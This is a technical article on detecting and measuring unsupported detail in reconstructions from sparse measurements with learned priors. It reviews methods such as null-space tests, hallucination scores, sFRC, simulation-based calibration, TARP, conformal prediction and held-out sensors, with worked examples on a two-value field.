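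The search worked on satellite images after Iagaru and colleagues cut their only 179 pairs of images into more than 160,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with a 4 × 4 low-resolution version. Many patches then had matches that looked different. For example, a patch in the middle of a forest could also have been farmland, which the researchers consider unlikely but possible.

The patch results can understate or overstate the ambiguity. A finite collection makes the estimated diameter too small. Judging each patch alone can make the ambiguity look greater than it is, because it ignores the patch's surroundings. For example, if a patch has forest on all sides, that is evidence against it being a farm.

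### Pasting in a different detail

Iagaru and colleagues also devised a test for one particular detail, which requires a linear forward model:

1. Check that the reconstruction looks realistic and fits the readings.
2. Choose a replacement for the suspect region from another image, such as a cyst, or plain tissue if the question is whether a cyst is real.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the replacement within that region.
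4. Remove the part of this difference that the instrument can measure, by projecting it onto the null space.
5. Add what is left to the reconstruction, and blend the edges.

The altered image fits the readings almost as well as the original, with small errors from blending. If it also looks realistic and has a different meaning, the measurements don't show which version is correct. If the projection ruins the replacement or leaves the original detail in place, the instrument measured the difference, and the original is more trustworthy.

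For the simulated eightfold faster MRI scans, the researchers added some blood vessels, removed others, exchanged the central ventricle and inserted a cyst in the pineal gland. All four altered scans looked realistic, but when the U-Net received measurements simulated from them, its reconstructions didn't show the changes. By contrast, much of an abnormal mass lay in the measurement space, so its projected version no longer resembled the original. A method that fitted the readings therefore could not have invented or missed the mass as it originally appeared.

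In the satellite experiments, the test could change the apparent condition of buildings, so the low-resolution image did not determine it. But when the researchers tried to remove a group of houses, the projection only blurred them, so the houses were probably real.

Step 1 and the final judgment are the weak points because people decide by eye what looks realistic. The MRI results also come from a simulation with one receiver coil, while real scanners usually have several. Each coil records the image differently, so real scanners have a smaller null space and might detect some of these details.

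### Comparing the posterior with the prior

Projection treats every unmeasured value the same, no matter how strongly the prior links it to a reading. Accounting for the strength of that link requires comparing the posterior with the prior.

In the two-value field, the reading reduces the variance of x₂ by 65% when ρ = 0.9 but by less than 1% when ρ = 0.1. In the second case, the reconstructed x₂ comes almost entirely from the prior. With a generative model, one can make the same comparison by drawing samples with and without the readings and mapping the ratio of their variances. Twenty posterior samples estimate each variance to within about 32%, which is enough to distinguish a 65% reduction from no reduction.

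To check whether the readings support a specific feature, it is better to compare how often it appears in prior and posterior samples than to rely on low posterior variance alone. In a region where every training field is nearly zero, posterior samples agree closely even if no sensor is nearby. Variance can also rise when readings are informative. If a storm has a prior probability of 0.1% and the readings raise it to 50%, the variance of its presence increases from 0.001 to 0.25.

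*Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors* (Sampson and Melchior, 2023) presents a method that avoids sampling. It compares how sharply the log-prior and the log-likelihood curve at the reconstruction when one pixel changes and the others stay fixed. The sharper the curve, the more strongly that term constrains the pixel. The *hallucination score* is the prior's curvature minus the likelihood's, and a positive score marks a pixel as dominated by the prior.

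A test of the score used a galaxy image with the right half deleted and a diffusion prior trained on about 600,000 galaxy models. The score was positive over most of the missing half, as it should be. But it was lower near the middle of the galaxy, where the prior was least certain, than at the outskirts, where the training galaxies were nearly always dark. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an error is likely. The calculation took about a quarter of a second on a laptop.

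The speed comes from ignoring how pixels depend on each other, and that dependence matters a great deal when sensors are sparse. For the two-value field, the score can be computed from the curvature of the prior, which is 1/(1 − ρ²) for both values, and the curvature of the likelihood, which is 4 for x₁ and zero for x₂.

| Value | ρ | Fall in variance due to the reading | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
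| x₁ (measured) | 0.9 | 80% | +1.26 |
| x₂ (not measured) | 0.9 | 65% | +5.26 |
| x₁ (measured) | 0.1 | 80% | −2.99 |
| x₂ (not measured) | 0.1 | 0.8% | +1.01 |

The score for x₂ is five times higher when the reading supports it well than when the reading hardly supports it. When ρ = 0.9, even the measured value x₁ is classified as dominated by the prior. A strong correlation makes the prior curve sharply, because each value then nearly determines the other, and this curvature raises both scores. Sampson and Melchior argue that such dependencies are usually small in images. In a smooth physical field with few sensors, reconstruction works mainly because of these dependencies, so the variance comparison is safer there.

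The reliability of that comparison depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model assumes ρ = 0.9 and the true value is 0.1, the comparison will show a 65% reduction in variance and wrongly mark x₂ as supported. An under-dispersed sampler that returns a variance of 0.01 will show a 99% reduction. A collapsed model errs in the other direction, showing no reduction where 65% was possible.

To catch the under-dispersed sampler, one can simulate readings for many fields drawn from the prior and fit a straight line that predicts x₂ from the reading. When ρ = 0.1, the line explains 0.8% of the variance, so only a strong nonlinear relationship could justify a reported variance reduction of 99%. The same check can reveal collapse, but it cannot reveal a wrong prior, because the simulated fields share its mistake.

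### Measures that need the true field

In a trial where the truth is known, subtracting it from the reconstruction gives the full error. Separating invented structure from noise and blur is harder, as is noticing a small false detail in a large, otherwise accurate image.

Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, compare distributions. They simulate noisy measurements of one true image 64 times and reconstruct each of them, which gives a distribution p of reconstructions. The reference distribution q is the true image plus ordinary noise, at the level that the reconstructions still appear to have. The index is the Hellinger distance between p and q:

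H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x̂) q(x̂)) dx̂)

The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In simulated electron microscopy of brain tissue, running more denoising steps reduced the mean squared error but increased the index, while better measurements reduced both.

The index cannot rank methods that are supposed to produce noise-free reconstructions. The reference for such a reconstruction is a single image, so the index is always 1, however accurate the method. Tivnan and colleagues defend this value by arguing that all the remaining variation is then hallucination. Blur also raises the index, because it shifts the average reconstruction away from the truth.

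The index also depends on image size. Suppose p and q are Gaussian with the same independent noise at each pixel, and the average reconstruction is off by 5% of the noise standard deviation at every pixel. The index is then 0.28 for a 16 × 16 patch and practically 1 for a 256 × 256 image. *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) recommends calculating the index on small patches.

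Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration developed a patch-based measure that compares one reconstruction with a fully sampled scan. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, build on Fourier ring correlation, which measures how well two images agree at each level of detail. Here f̂₁ and f̂₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two images, and the sums run over a ring of frequencies with about the same wavelength:

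FRC = Σ f̂₁ f̂₂* / √(Σ|f̂₁|² · Σ|f̂₂|²)

Scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC) calculates the Fourier ring correlation between matching patches of the two images. The correlation normally falls as detail gets finer. For each patch, sFRC finds the spatial frequency at which the correlation drops below a cutoff, such as 0.5 for CT, and flags the patch if that frequency is too low. Kc and colleagues set the frequency limit using hallucinations they had already identified, either with a medical officer's advice or from the null-space maps of Bhadra and colleagues.

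The next table shows how many patches sFRC flagged out of the 196 in four MRI test scans. Total variation is a classical method that favors images with few changes in brightness.

| Reconstruction | Share of data used | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | All | 1.0% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | 1/2 | 11.2% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | 1/3 | 30.6% |
| Total variation | 1/3 | 21.4% |
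| U-Net | 1/3 | 21.9% |

Kc and colleagues call these figures hallucination rates, but the highest came from a plain inverse Fourier transform, which has no learned prior and can't hallucinate in the sense used by Bhadra and colleagues. In Kc and colleagues' CT tests, simple interpolation also had a high rate, 37% to 39%, compared with 4% to 7% for two generative adversarial networks. sFRC evidently detects any loss of medium-scale detail, including blur and the ghost images that undersampling produces. Its output is best used as a list of places for an expert to inspect.

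sFRC can detect errors that averages over the whole image miss. On familiar data, one of the CT networks had a higher PSNR than the other (39.9 versus 36.7 decibels) but slightly more flagged patches (4.2% versus 3.7%). The researchers acknowledge that some of the extra flags may be false alarms. sFRC also missed some real errors, including a distorted fold in the brain that the null-space map missed too. Its results also depend on the settings. In a CT scan reconstructed from 36 views, sFRC flagged nothing at first, then flagged several patches after the researchers tightened the limit and made the patches smaller. A medical officer confirmed that these patches contained errors, such as false dark bands.

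### How well do the measures detect planted hallucinations?

Testing a detector requires images in which the locations of the hallucinations are known. Experts can't mark these locations reliably. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for Kim and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

HalluGen deliberately adds hallucinations to reconstructions. It runs DPS as usual outside a few chosen patches and changes the guidance inside them. For an intrinsic hallucination, it pushes the patch away from the measurements. For an extrinsic one, it keeps the fit to the measurements but pushes the patch away from the true image, in both pixel values and features extracted by a pretrained image network. The diffusion prior keeps the result realistic. Two experts who tried to tell these images from ordinary DPS reconstructions were right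 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

Kim and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,450 simulated low-quality brain scans: one clean, one with intrinsic hallucinations and one with extrinsic hallucinations. They measured how well various scores separated the hallucinated versions from the clean ones. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a score ranks a random hallucinated image as worse than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column covers 300 hand-labeled real outputs from three restoration networks.

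| Measure | Needs the true image? | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Yes | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | Yes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | Yes | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | Yes | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE | Yes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Trained detector | No | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The standard measures were nearly useless for extrinsic hallucinations, even with the true image for comparison. Multi-scale SSIM usually gave the hallucinated version the better score. SHAFE, which Kim and colleagues designed, compares the features of matching patches and gives the most weight to the worst matches, so that averaging doesn't hide a small error. The version in the table, the best of three on real outputs, still missed 30% of the planted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 26% of the clean images.

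The trained detector is the only entry that could check a new scan. It is a network trained on HalluGen's examples that takes the reconstruction and the measurements as input. It reached an AUC of 0.77 for extrinsic hallucinations, but if the planted structure fitted the measurements and was just as plausible as the clean version, there would be nothing to detect. The network must therefore have learned either that some structures are less plausible than others or that HalluGen leaves traces in the images. Its result on real outputs suggests that it didn't rely only on the traces, though the labels for those outputs probably contain many errors, given how poorly the experts agreed.

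### Removing the suspect feature

Radio astronomers can test a feature without the true image or a trained detector. In *Uncertainty quantification for radio interferometric imaging*, Cai, Pereyra and McEwen (2017) replace the feature with background and check whether the altered image is still credible. An image is credible if it lies in the *highest posterior density region*, the set of most probable images that together hold, say, 95% of the posterior probability. If the altered image falls outside this set, the data support the feature. The second part of that work (2017) gives a faster version and a variant for fine structure, which smooths that part of the image instead of replacing it with background. *Sparse Bayesian mass-mapping with uncertainties* (2018) applies the test to maps of dark matter.

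If the altered image stays inside the region, Cai and colleagues conclude that the data don't strongly support the feature. *Scalable Bayesian uncertainty quantification with data-driven priors for radio interferometric imaging* (2023), which uses a learned prior, treats the same outcome as inconclusive. The more cautious reading is right, because these regions are very large for large images. For a Gaussian posterior over 10,000 values, the 95% region extends 101 standard deviations from the mean in every direction. Removing a feature that the data support at 20 standard deviations could still leave the image well inside the region.

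Comparing the two versions directly avoids this problem. Let T be the increase in the squared residuals when the feature is removed, divided by the noise variance:

T = (‖y − A(x_without)‖² − ‖y − A(x_with)‖²) / σ²

For Gaussian noise, the readings are e^(T/2) times as probable with the feature as without it. The table applies this to real waves of amplitude 1, again with six sensors and a noise variance of 0.25.

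| Wave removed | Average T | e^(T/2) |
|---|---|---|
| sin(πx/Δ) | 0 | 1 |
| sin(0.99πx/Δ) | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| sin(πx/Δ), shifted by Δ/2 | 24 | about 160,000 |

The data support only the shifted wave. T needs to be well above the number of values the method could adjust to create the feature, because fitting noise alone raises T by about 1 per value. For example, a patch with 20 adjustable values can reach T = 20 by chance.

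The replacement has to be realistic, and the rest of the field must be free to adapt to it. Suppose the sensor measures only x₁ and reads 1.5, and a reconstruction has x₁ = 1.20 and x₂ = 1.08. Changing only x₂, to −1.08, doesn't affect the residual, so T is zero whatever ρ is. But if ρ = 0.9, the new pair is very implausible under the prior, and letting x₁ adapt moves it to 0.10, far from the reading. Averaged over all values of x₁, the reading is about 755 times as probable with x₂ = 1.08 as with −1.08. If ρ = 0.1, x₁ hardly has to change and the ratio is only 1.3.

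Bayesian uncertainty quantification by optimisation (BUQO) automates part of this. It searches for any image that lacks the feature and still lies in the credible region, so the result doesn't depend on the quality of a single replacement. *A Plug-and-Play Method with Inpainting Network for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging* (2023) uses a neural network to fill the area where the feature was removed, which gives a more realistic replacement than a hand-written rule.

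For a reconstructed field with a suspicious eddy or storm cell, the test could go as follows:

1. Replace the feature with a realistic alternative, for example from another sample or by letting a generative model refill the region.
2. Keep that region fixed and let the rest of the field adapt to the readings and the prior.
3. Calculate T, and check that the altered field is still about as plausible under the prior as the original.
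4. Repeat with several alternatives. If one of them fits about as well and is equally plausible, the readings do not establish the feature.
5. Simulate readings from a field that really contains such a feature and run the same steps, to find out whether the sensors could have supported it at all.

Steps 1 to 3 use the prior, so a wrong prior can still make the result misleading. A model that assumes ρ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.1 will give odds of 755 to 1 for a sign when the reading supports odds of only 1.3 to 1. Repeating the test with a prior from a different simulator or training set would show how much the result depends on the prior.

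## How can a model's stated uncertainty be tested?

Many checks for unsupported detail rely on the spread of a model's samples, so they mislead when that spread is wrong. A stated interval can be judged by its coverage and its width. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value, and it should match the stated level, such as 95%. *Width* is the distance between the interval's ends. If two models both have the right coverage, the one with narrower intervals has learned more from the readings.

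A fair test of coverage needs many known truths, not just one. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a correct program seems to miss the truth, while a faulty one seems to succeed because its intervals are far too wide.

### Ranking the truth among the samples

*Simulation-based calibration* (SBC), the method that Talts and colleagues propose, creates those truths by simulation:

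1. Draw a field from the prior.
2. Apply the forward model and add noise to get simulated readings.
3. Give the readings to the model and draw L posterior samples.
4. Choose one quantity, such as the value at one location, and count how many samples fall below the true value. This count is the truth's rank, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat for many fields and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is correct, the truth and the samples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the truth is equally likely to take any rank among the samples and the rank histogram is flat. Samples that spread too little produce a U shape, because the truth often falls outside their range. Samples that spread too widely produce a hump in the middle, and biased samples produce a slope. If the model returns 19 samples of x₂ with variance 0.01 in the two-value field with ρ = 0.1, the truth will fall outside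 their range about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for a correct posterior.

Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulated fields for each bar of the histogram, so 20 bars need 400 fields. A diffusion sampler that takes 1,000 steps per sample and draws 19 samples per field would then need 7.6 million network evaluations.

SBC tests calibration averaged over the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that even exact Bayesian inference is generally not calibrated for one particular true value. In the two-value field, the correct 95% interval for x₁ contains the true value 97% of the time when x₁ = 0 but only 76% of the time when x₁ = 3, because the prior pulls every estimate towards zero. Even a perfect model's intervals can therefore miss rare extremes more often than the stated level suggests.

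### Why a collapsed model passes

Suppose a model ignores the sensor on x₁ and always returns the prior. Its 95% interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96, a width of 3.92, while the correct interval is 1.75 wide. The true values come from the same prior, so the model's interval still contains 95% of them and the rank histogram is flat. A model with posterior collapse therefore passes SBC if the test ranks only values of the field.

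It passes because errors at different readings cancel, as the next table shows. The correct interval contains the true value 95% of the time at every reading.

| Reading of x₁ | Correct 95% interval | Share of truths inside the collapsed model's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.88 to 0.88 | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.32 to 2.08 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.72 to 2.48 | 79% |
| 2.5 | 1.12 to 2.88 | 46% |
| 3 | 1.52 to 3.28 | 16% |

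Checking coverage separately for each measurement would expose the collapse. But as *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) notes, a dataset typically contains only one truth for each measurement, which is too few to estimate a coverage percentage.

Width is easier to check. Another option is the *information gained*, which is the average log-probability the model assigns to the true value minus the average the prior assigns to it. The table compares width and information gained for x₂.

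| Model's samples of x₂ | Width of 95% interval | Coverage | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ρ = 0.9 | 2.33 | 95% | 0.52 |
| Collapsed, ρ = 0.9 | 3.92 | 95% | 0 |
| Correct, ρ = 0.1 | 3.90 | 95% | 0.004 |
| Under-dispersed, ρ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 16% | −47 |

Width means little without coverage, because width alone would favor the under-dispersed model. Information gained penalises both faults in one number, but a value near zero can also be correct, as it is when ρ = 0.1. The straight-line check from the previous section can show whether a near-zero value is correct. Diffusion models don't directly give the probability of a field, so in practice one has to estimate it from samples, a few values at a time.

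*Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026) reports that the 90% intervals from its diffusion model contained the truth between 88.6% and 93.5% of the time on four power systems. A weighted least-squares method was also calibrated, but "only by being wide", so its intervals gave little information. The coverage figures leave out signals that hardly ever change, because any method covers those. Including the dark background of a medical scan could similarly inflate a model's average coverage.

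### Tests that depend on the readings

SBC can detect a model that returns the prior, provided that the ranked quantity depends on the readings as well as on the field. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed this, though many researchers had believed it was impossible. The paper recommends ranking the likelihood p(y | x), which measures how well a field fits the readings. The true field fits them to within the noise, while most draws from the prior don't. In a test of a model that always returned the prior, the likelihood ranks were clearly wrong after a handful of simulations.

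*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a related test called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points). It picks a reference point and counts how many samples lie closer to that point than the truth does. For a correct posterior, every count is again equally likely. TARP needs only distances, so it works on whole fields and on models that can't calculate probabilities.

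Lemos and colleagues prove that a posterior is correct if it passes their test for every possible placement of the reference points, including placements that depend on the readings. Placements that depend on the readings are essential, because in their experiment a model that always returned the prior passed when they placed the points at random but failed when they placed them near the first reading.

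In the two-value field, the reading can serve as the reference point. For x₁, this is the same test as ranking the likelihood, because values closer to the reading have higher likelihood. The table shows how often the truth is larger than a random sample, and how often it is closer to the reading than a random sample is.

| Comparison | Correct posterior | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, which is larger | 50% | 50% |
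| x₁, which is closer to the reading | 50% | 80% |
| x₂, which is larger | 50% | 50% |
| x₂, which is closer to the reading, ρ = 0.9 | 50% | 74% |
| x₂, which is closer to the reading, ρ = 0.1 | 50% | 52% |

The rows for x₂ matter most for sparse sensors. The likelihood depends only on x₁, so a model that handled x₁ correctly but always drew x₂ from the prior would pass the likelihood test. Detecting this failure requires a quantity that links the unmeasured point to the reading. When ρ = 0.1, about 3,300 simulated fields, with one sample each, would be needed to put the 52% two standard errors above 50%. But the failure does little harm in that case, because the reading barely helps with x₂.

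A model can also use only some of its readings. In a test with three data points, Modrák and colleagues needed about 20 simulations to detect that a model had not used one of them. With 20 data points, the overall likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the unused point alone revealed the problem fairly quickly. For a sensor network, this suggests ranking each sensor's likelihood separately.

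Correct coverage at every point doesn't guarantee correct patterns across points. Modrák and colleagues tested a posterior that treated two quantities as independent when their correlation was 0.8. It passed the test for each quantity alone but failed for their sum and difference. Its intervals for the sum are 25% too narrow, and those for the difference are 2.2 times as wide as they should be. Point-by-point coverage is therefore poor evidence that the intervals for a total, such as rainfall over a river basin, are correct.

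No version of SBC tests the prior, because the simulated true values are drawn from it. The earlier model with the wrong prior would pass SBC, even though its 95% intervals for x₂ contain the true value only 66% of the time. Talts and colleagues note that SBC validates the computation, and that the model's assumptions need separate checks against real data.

### What happened when researchers tested diffusion samplers

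In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification of Plug-and-Play Diffusion Priors for Inverse Problems Solving*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of guiding a pretrained diffusion model. They warn of an "accuracy trap", in which a sample that doesn't belong to the true posterior can lie closer to the truth than one that does. A high PSNR is therefore no evidence that a method samples correctly.

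Methods fall into three groups, according to what the spread of their outputs can be expected to represent. *Posterior-targeting* methods would sample the true posterior in an ideal limit, such as with unlimited candidate samples, or "particles". *Heuristic* methods give outputs that vary from run to run, but nothing guarantees that this variation matches the posterior. *Maximiser-like* methods search for one good answer and return nearly the same one each time.

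The first toy experiment measured all 16 values of a field directly, so noise in the readings was the only source of uncertainty. It drew 100 samples for each of 20 sets of readings and checked the 95% intervals.

| Method | Class | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| MCG-Diff, PnP-DM | Posterior-targeting | Close to 95% |
| FPS | Posterior-targeting | Far too low |
| DDRM | Heuristic | Close to 95% |
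| DAPS | Heuristic | Nearer to 95% than the other heuristic methods below, but with much wider intervals |
| DPS, DiffPIR, DDNM | Heuristic | Well below 95% |
| REDDiff | Maximiser-like | Near zero |

Several methods had almost the same error, yet their coverage ranged from about 10% to about 95%.

The second experiment used a forward model that measured some directions of the field and left the others unmeasured, in its null space. The correct variance is small in the measured directions, where only noise matters, and larger in the null space. MCG-Diff came close, with slightly too little variance in the null space, while PnP-DM had too much in both. DiffPIR and DDNM were nearly right in the null space but had too little variance in the measured directions, where DAPS had far too much. FPS has a theoretical guarantee, but it relies on inverting the forward model, which is impossible when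 there is a null space, and its variance there was far too large.

Qiu and colleagues then tested realistic problems, where the true variance is unknown, but some of the variances they report still can't be right. One task was to image an object from the waves it scatters to 360 receivers. DDNM and DDRM had the same average variance, but DDRM's PSNR was 5.3 decibels lower, so its squared error was 3.4 times as large. An exact sampler's squared error is on average twice its variance, so at most one of the two can have the right variance. With 180 receivers, DDRM's error rose further, but its variance fell by more than half.

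The amount of computation also affected the stated uncertainty. When the researchers raised the number of particles to 64, from 20 for FPS and 16 for MCG-Diff, the variance in the 180-receiver task roughly quadrupled, while the PSNR changed by less than 0.1 decibels. Accuracy alone would therefore have given little reason to use more particles.

They also applied a prior trained on one collection of chest CT scans to a lung-cancer patient's scan from another collection. Compared with a scan of the kind the prior was trained on, squared error was 2.0 to 4.7 times as large for the five methods tested. The variance of the samples was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as large, which was not enough to account for the extra error.

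*A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) made the true posterior available for a wider range of priors. Its test signals have 64 values, each equal to the previous value plus a random jump. A *Gibbs sampler*, which repeatedly redraws one group of variables given the others, can sample the true posterior for such signals directly. The benchmark used 200,000 of these samples as a reference for each set of measurements. It also replaced the trained denoising network with a Gibbs sampler, so the remaining errors came almost entirely from the guidance and its settings.

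The next table shows how often a region that should contain the true signal 90% of the time did so. The task was to fill gaps in data where each value had a 40% chance of being measured.

| Type of jump | Gibbs reference | DPS | DiffPIR | DPnP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 89% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| Laplace | 90% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Heavy-tailed (Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom) | 91% | 15% | 0% | 13% |
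| Sometimes exactly zero | 86% | 100% | 100% | 41% |

With Gaussian jumps and a trained network, the average of 50 DPS samples had a squared error only about 3.5% above the minimum, but coverage was 0%. Samples can therefore have an accurate average even when their stated uncertainty is wrong.

A coverage of zero sounds worse than it is, because the region covers all 64 values at once. Small errors in spread add up over many values. For a Gaussian posterior with the correct mean, the effect is as follows:

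| Sample variance, as a share of the correct variance | Coverage of a 90% interval for one value | Coverage of a 90% region for 64 values |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 88% | 74% |
| 80% | 86% | 49% |
| 50% | 76% | 1% |

Samples with half the correct variance would be enough to produce the zeros, and unmodified DPS had about half the correct variance in the earlier single-value example. Zach and colleagues also tuned each method to minimise the error of its average, so other settings might give better coverage. Even so, none of the three methods was reliably calibrated. This is consistent with what Burns and Fridovich-Keil found, that approximate guidance misjudges the posterior's spread during sampling.

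The 100% figures are not a success either. Zach and colleagues point out that a method could reach 100% by always returning the same extremely improbable signal. The figures here probably arise because the true signals contain jumps of exactly zero, while the diffusion samples contain tiny non-zero jumps, which make the samples far less probable than the true signals.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adjusts a model's intervals using fields whose truth is known. It works with any reconstruction method and makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. A simple version for one value of the field goes as follows:

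1. Reconstruct n calibration fields whose true values are known.
2. For each, divide the size of the error by the standard deviation that the model stated.
3. Sort these n scores and take the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new field, report the estimate plus or minus q stated standard deviations.

The guarantee requires the new field to be *exchangeable* with the calibration fields, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. The new field's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list, so it is at most q with at least 95% probability. This requires at least 19 calibration fields, and with exactly 19, q is the largest calibration score.

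The procedure repairs coverage but can't recover information that the model failed to use. For x₂ in the two-value field, with plenty of calibration data, it would have these effects:

| Model | Width before | Width after | Correct width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-dispersed, ρ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Collapsed, ρ = 0.9 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 2.33 |
| Wrong prior (assumes ρ = 0.9, true ρ = 0.1) | 2.33 | 4.81 | 3.90 |

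All three models end up with 95% coverage. The collapsed model was already calibrated, so its intervals stay the same. The model with the wrong prior gets intervals even wider than those of a prediction made without the sensor data.

The 95% is also an average over all fields. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) cautions that conformal regions may not be valid for every observation. If storms occur on 4% of days, a method can fail to cover the true field on every storm day and still reach 95% coverage overall, as long as it covers the true field on 99% of the other days.

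Stated uncertainty can fail in the same way in particular regions of a map. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026) mapped the coverage of 95% intervals over 200 simulated problems that involved locating two sources. Coverage was about right near the boundaries and slightly too low in the interior, where the sources were. Users care most about the interior, and an average over all grid points would partly hide the shortfall there.

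One can calibrate separately for a group, such as all points more than 150 kilometres from a sensor. Each group needs at least 19 calibration examples of its own, and its members must be identifiable without knowing the truth, so "days with a storm the sensors missed" cannot be a group.

Exchangeability fails when the calibration fields come from a simulator and the new field from nature, or when somebody moves the sensors after calibration. Real calibration fields would solve the first problem, but sparse sensors don't provide complete fields. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) avoids the need for them by estimating the error from the noisy measurements themselves. Its coverage was nearly perfect for removing noise and blur, but it leaves forward models without full rank, which include every sparse sensor network, to future work.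 *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a technique based on symmetries, such as the assumption that a shifted image is as plausible as the original. Without true fields, calibrating uncertainty in the unmeasured part of a field requires an assumption of this kind.

### Held-out sensors

The weather studies withheld data from some stations to measure a reconstruction's error. Researchers can also use withheld readings to test a model's uncertainty intervals without knowing the true field, by counting how often the intervals contain those readings. In MRI, they can withhold some of the measured frequencies instead.

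The hidden reading is noisy, so the test has to add the noise variance to the model's variance. Suppose a second sensor, also with noise of variance 0.25, measures x₂. With ρ = 0.9, the correct variance for its reading is 0.352 + 0.25 = 0.602. Without the noise term, a perfect model would look overconfident, because its 95% intervals would contain only 87% of the readings. The next table includes the noise.

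| Model | True ρ | Width of 95% interval for the hidden reading | Coverage | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 3.04 | 95% | 0.60 |
| Collapsed | 0.9 | 4.38 | 95% | 1.25 |
| Wrong prior (assumes ρ = 0.9) | 0.1 | 3.04 | 75% | 1.75 |

Checking predictions against a withheld sensor reveals a wrong prior because the sensor's readings come from the real system. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) can't do this because it uses data simulated from the model. A collapsed model again has correct coverage, so the collapse is visible only in the width of its prediction intervals and the size of its errors.

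The test needs many hidden readings. If a model's 95% intervals actually contain only 80% of readings, ten independent intervals will still all contain their readings 11% of the time. With 1,000 independent readings, the standard error of a 95% coverage estimate is 0.7 percentage points. Errors tend to be correlated between neighboring stations and between consecutive hours, so real networks provide fewer independent tests than readings.

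Hidden sensors also represent only the kinds of places where people install sensors. If stations cluster around cities, a randomly hidden station usually has a close neighbour, while most of the map does not. Hiding whole clusters at once is a better test of the model's uncertainty far from any station, but it still can't test places that never have stations, such as the open water of the Great Lakes in the weather benchmark described earlier.

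Hidden sensors cannot test a model's uncertainty about some patterns. If all the sensors, including the hidden ones, sit at multiples of Δ, the wave sin(πx/Δ) is zero at every sensor, so a model could give any interval for the wave's amplitude and pass.

Fine structure is hard to test even when sensors are in good positions, because each provides only a single value. Suppose a model replaced all its small eddies with independent random noise of the same variance at every point. The map would no longer contain any eddies, but coverage at each hidden sensor would stay the same. Testing the shape of eddies requires several hidden sensors close together, to compare the differences between their readings with the differences between the same locations in the model's samples. Stations 50 kilometres apart are too widely spaced to test the shape of a storm cell 10 kilometres wide.

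## What reduces unsupported detail, and what does it cost?

If sensor data cannot constrain a fine structure, an algorithm can recover it only from the prior. The surest remedy is therefore to take different measurements. The alternatives are to change how the model samples, which physical laws its output must satisfy, or what users are shown. These usually cost less than new sensors, but most do not shrink the null space.

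### Adding or moving sensors

In the two-value field with ρ = 0.1, the sensor on x₁ leaves a variance of 0.20 for x₁ and 0.992 for x₂. A second, equally noisy sensor would lower the variance of x₂ only to 0.991 if placed on x₁, but to 0.20 if placed on x₂. Placing the next sensor where the posterior variance is largest is therefore the right choice here. This simple rule also works for the wave sin(πx/Δ), which is zero at every existing sensor. If only the wave's amplitude is unknown, the variance is largest halfway between sensors, and one new sensor there reduces the amplitude's variance from 1 to 0.20.

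Chakraborty, Kim and Maulik (2026), in *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion*, apply this rule to simulated turbulence. They draw several forecasts from a diffusion model and place sensors where the forecasts differ most, keeping a minimum distance between sensors. Drawing the forecasts takes a lot of computation, so they also propose a second network that predicts where the forecast will be wrong.

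The largest variance isn't always the best target, because a reading also provides information about other points. If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance C, a sensor at point i with noise variance σ² reduces the total variance of the field by

Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ² / (Cᵢᵢ + σ²)

Suppose one isolated point has variance 1, and ten other points have variance 0.8 each and always move together. If the sensor noise variance σ² is 0.25, a sensor on the isolated point reduces the total variance by 0.8, and a sensor on any of the ten reduces it by 6.1.

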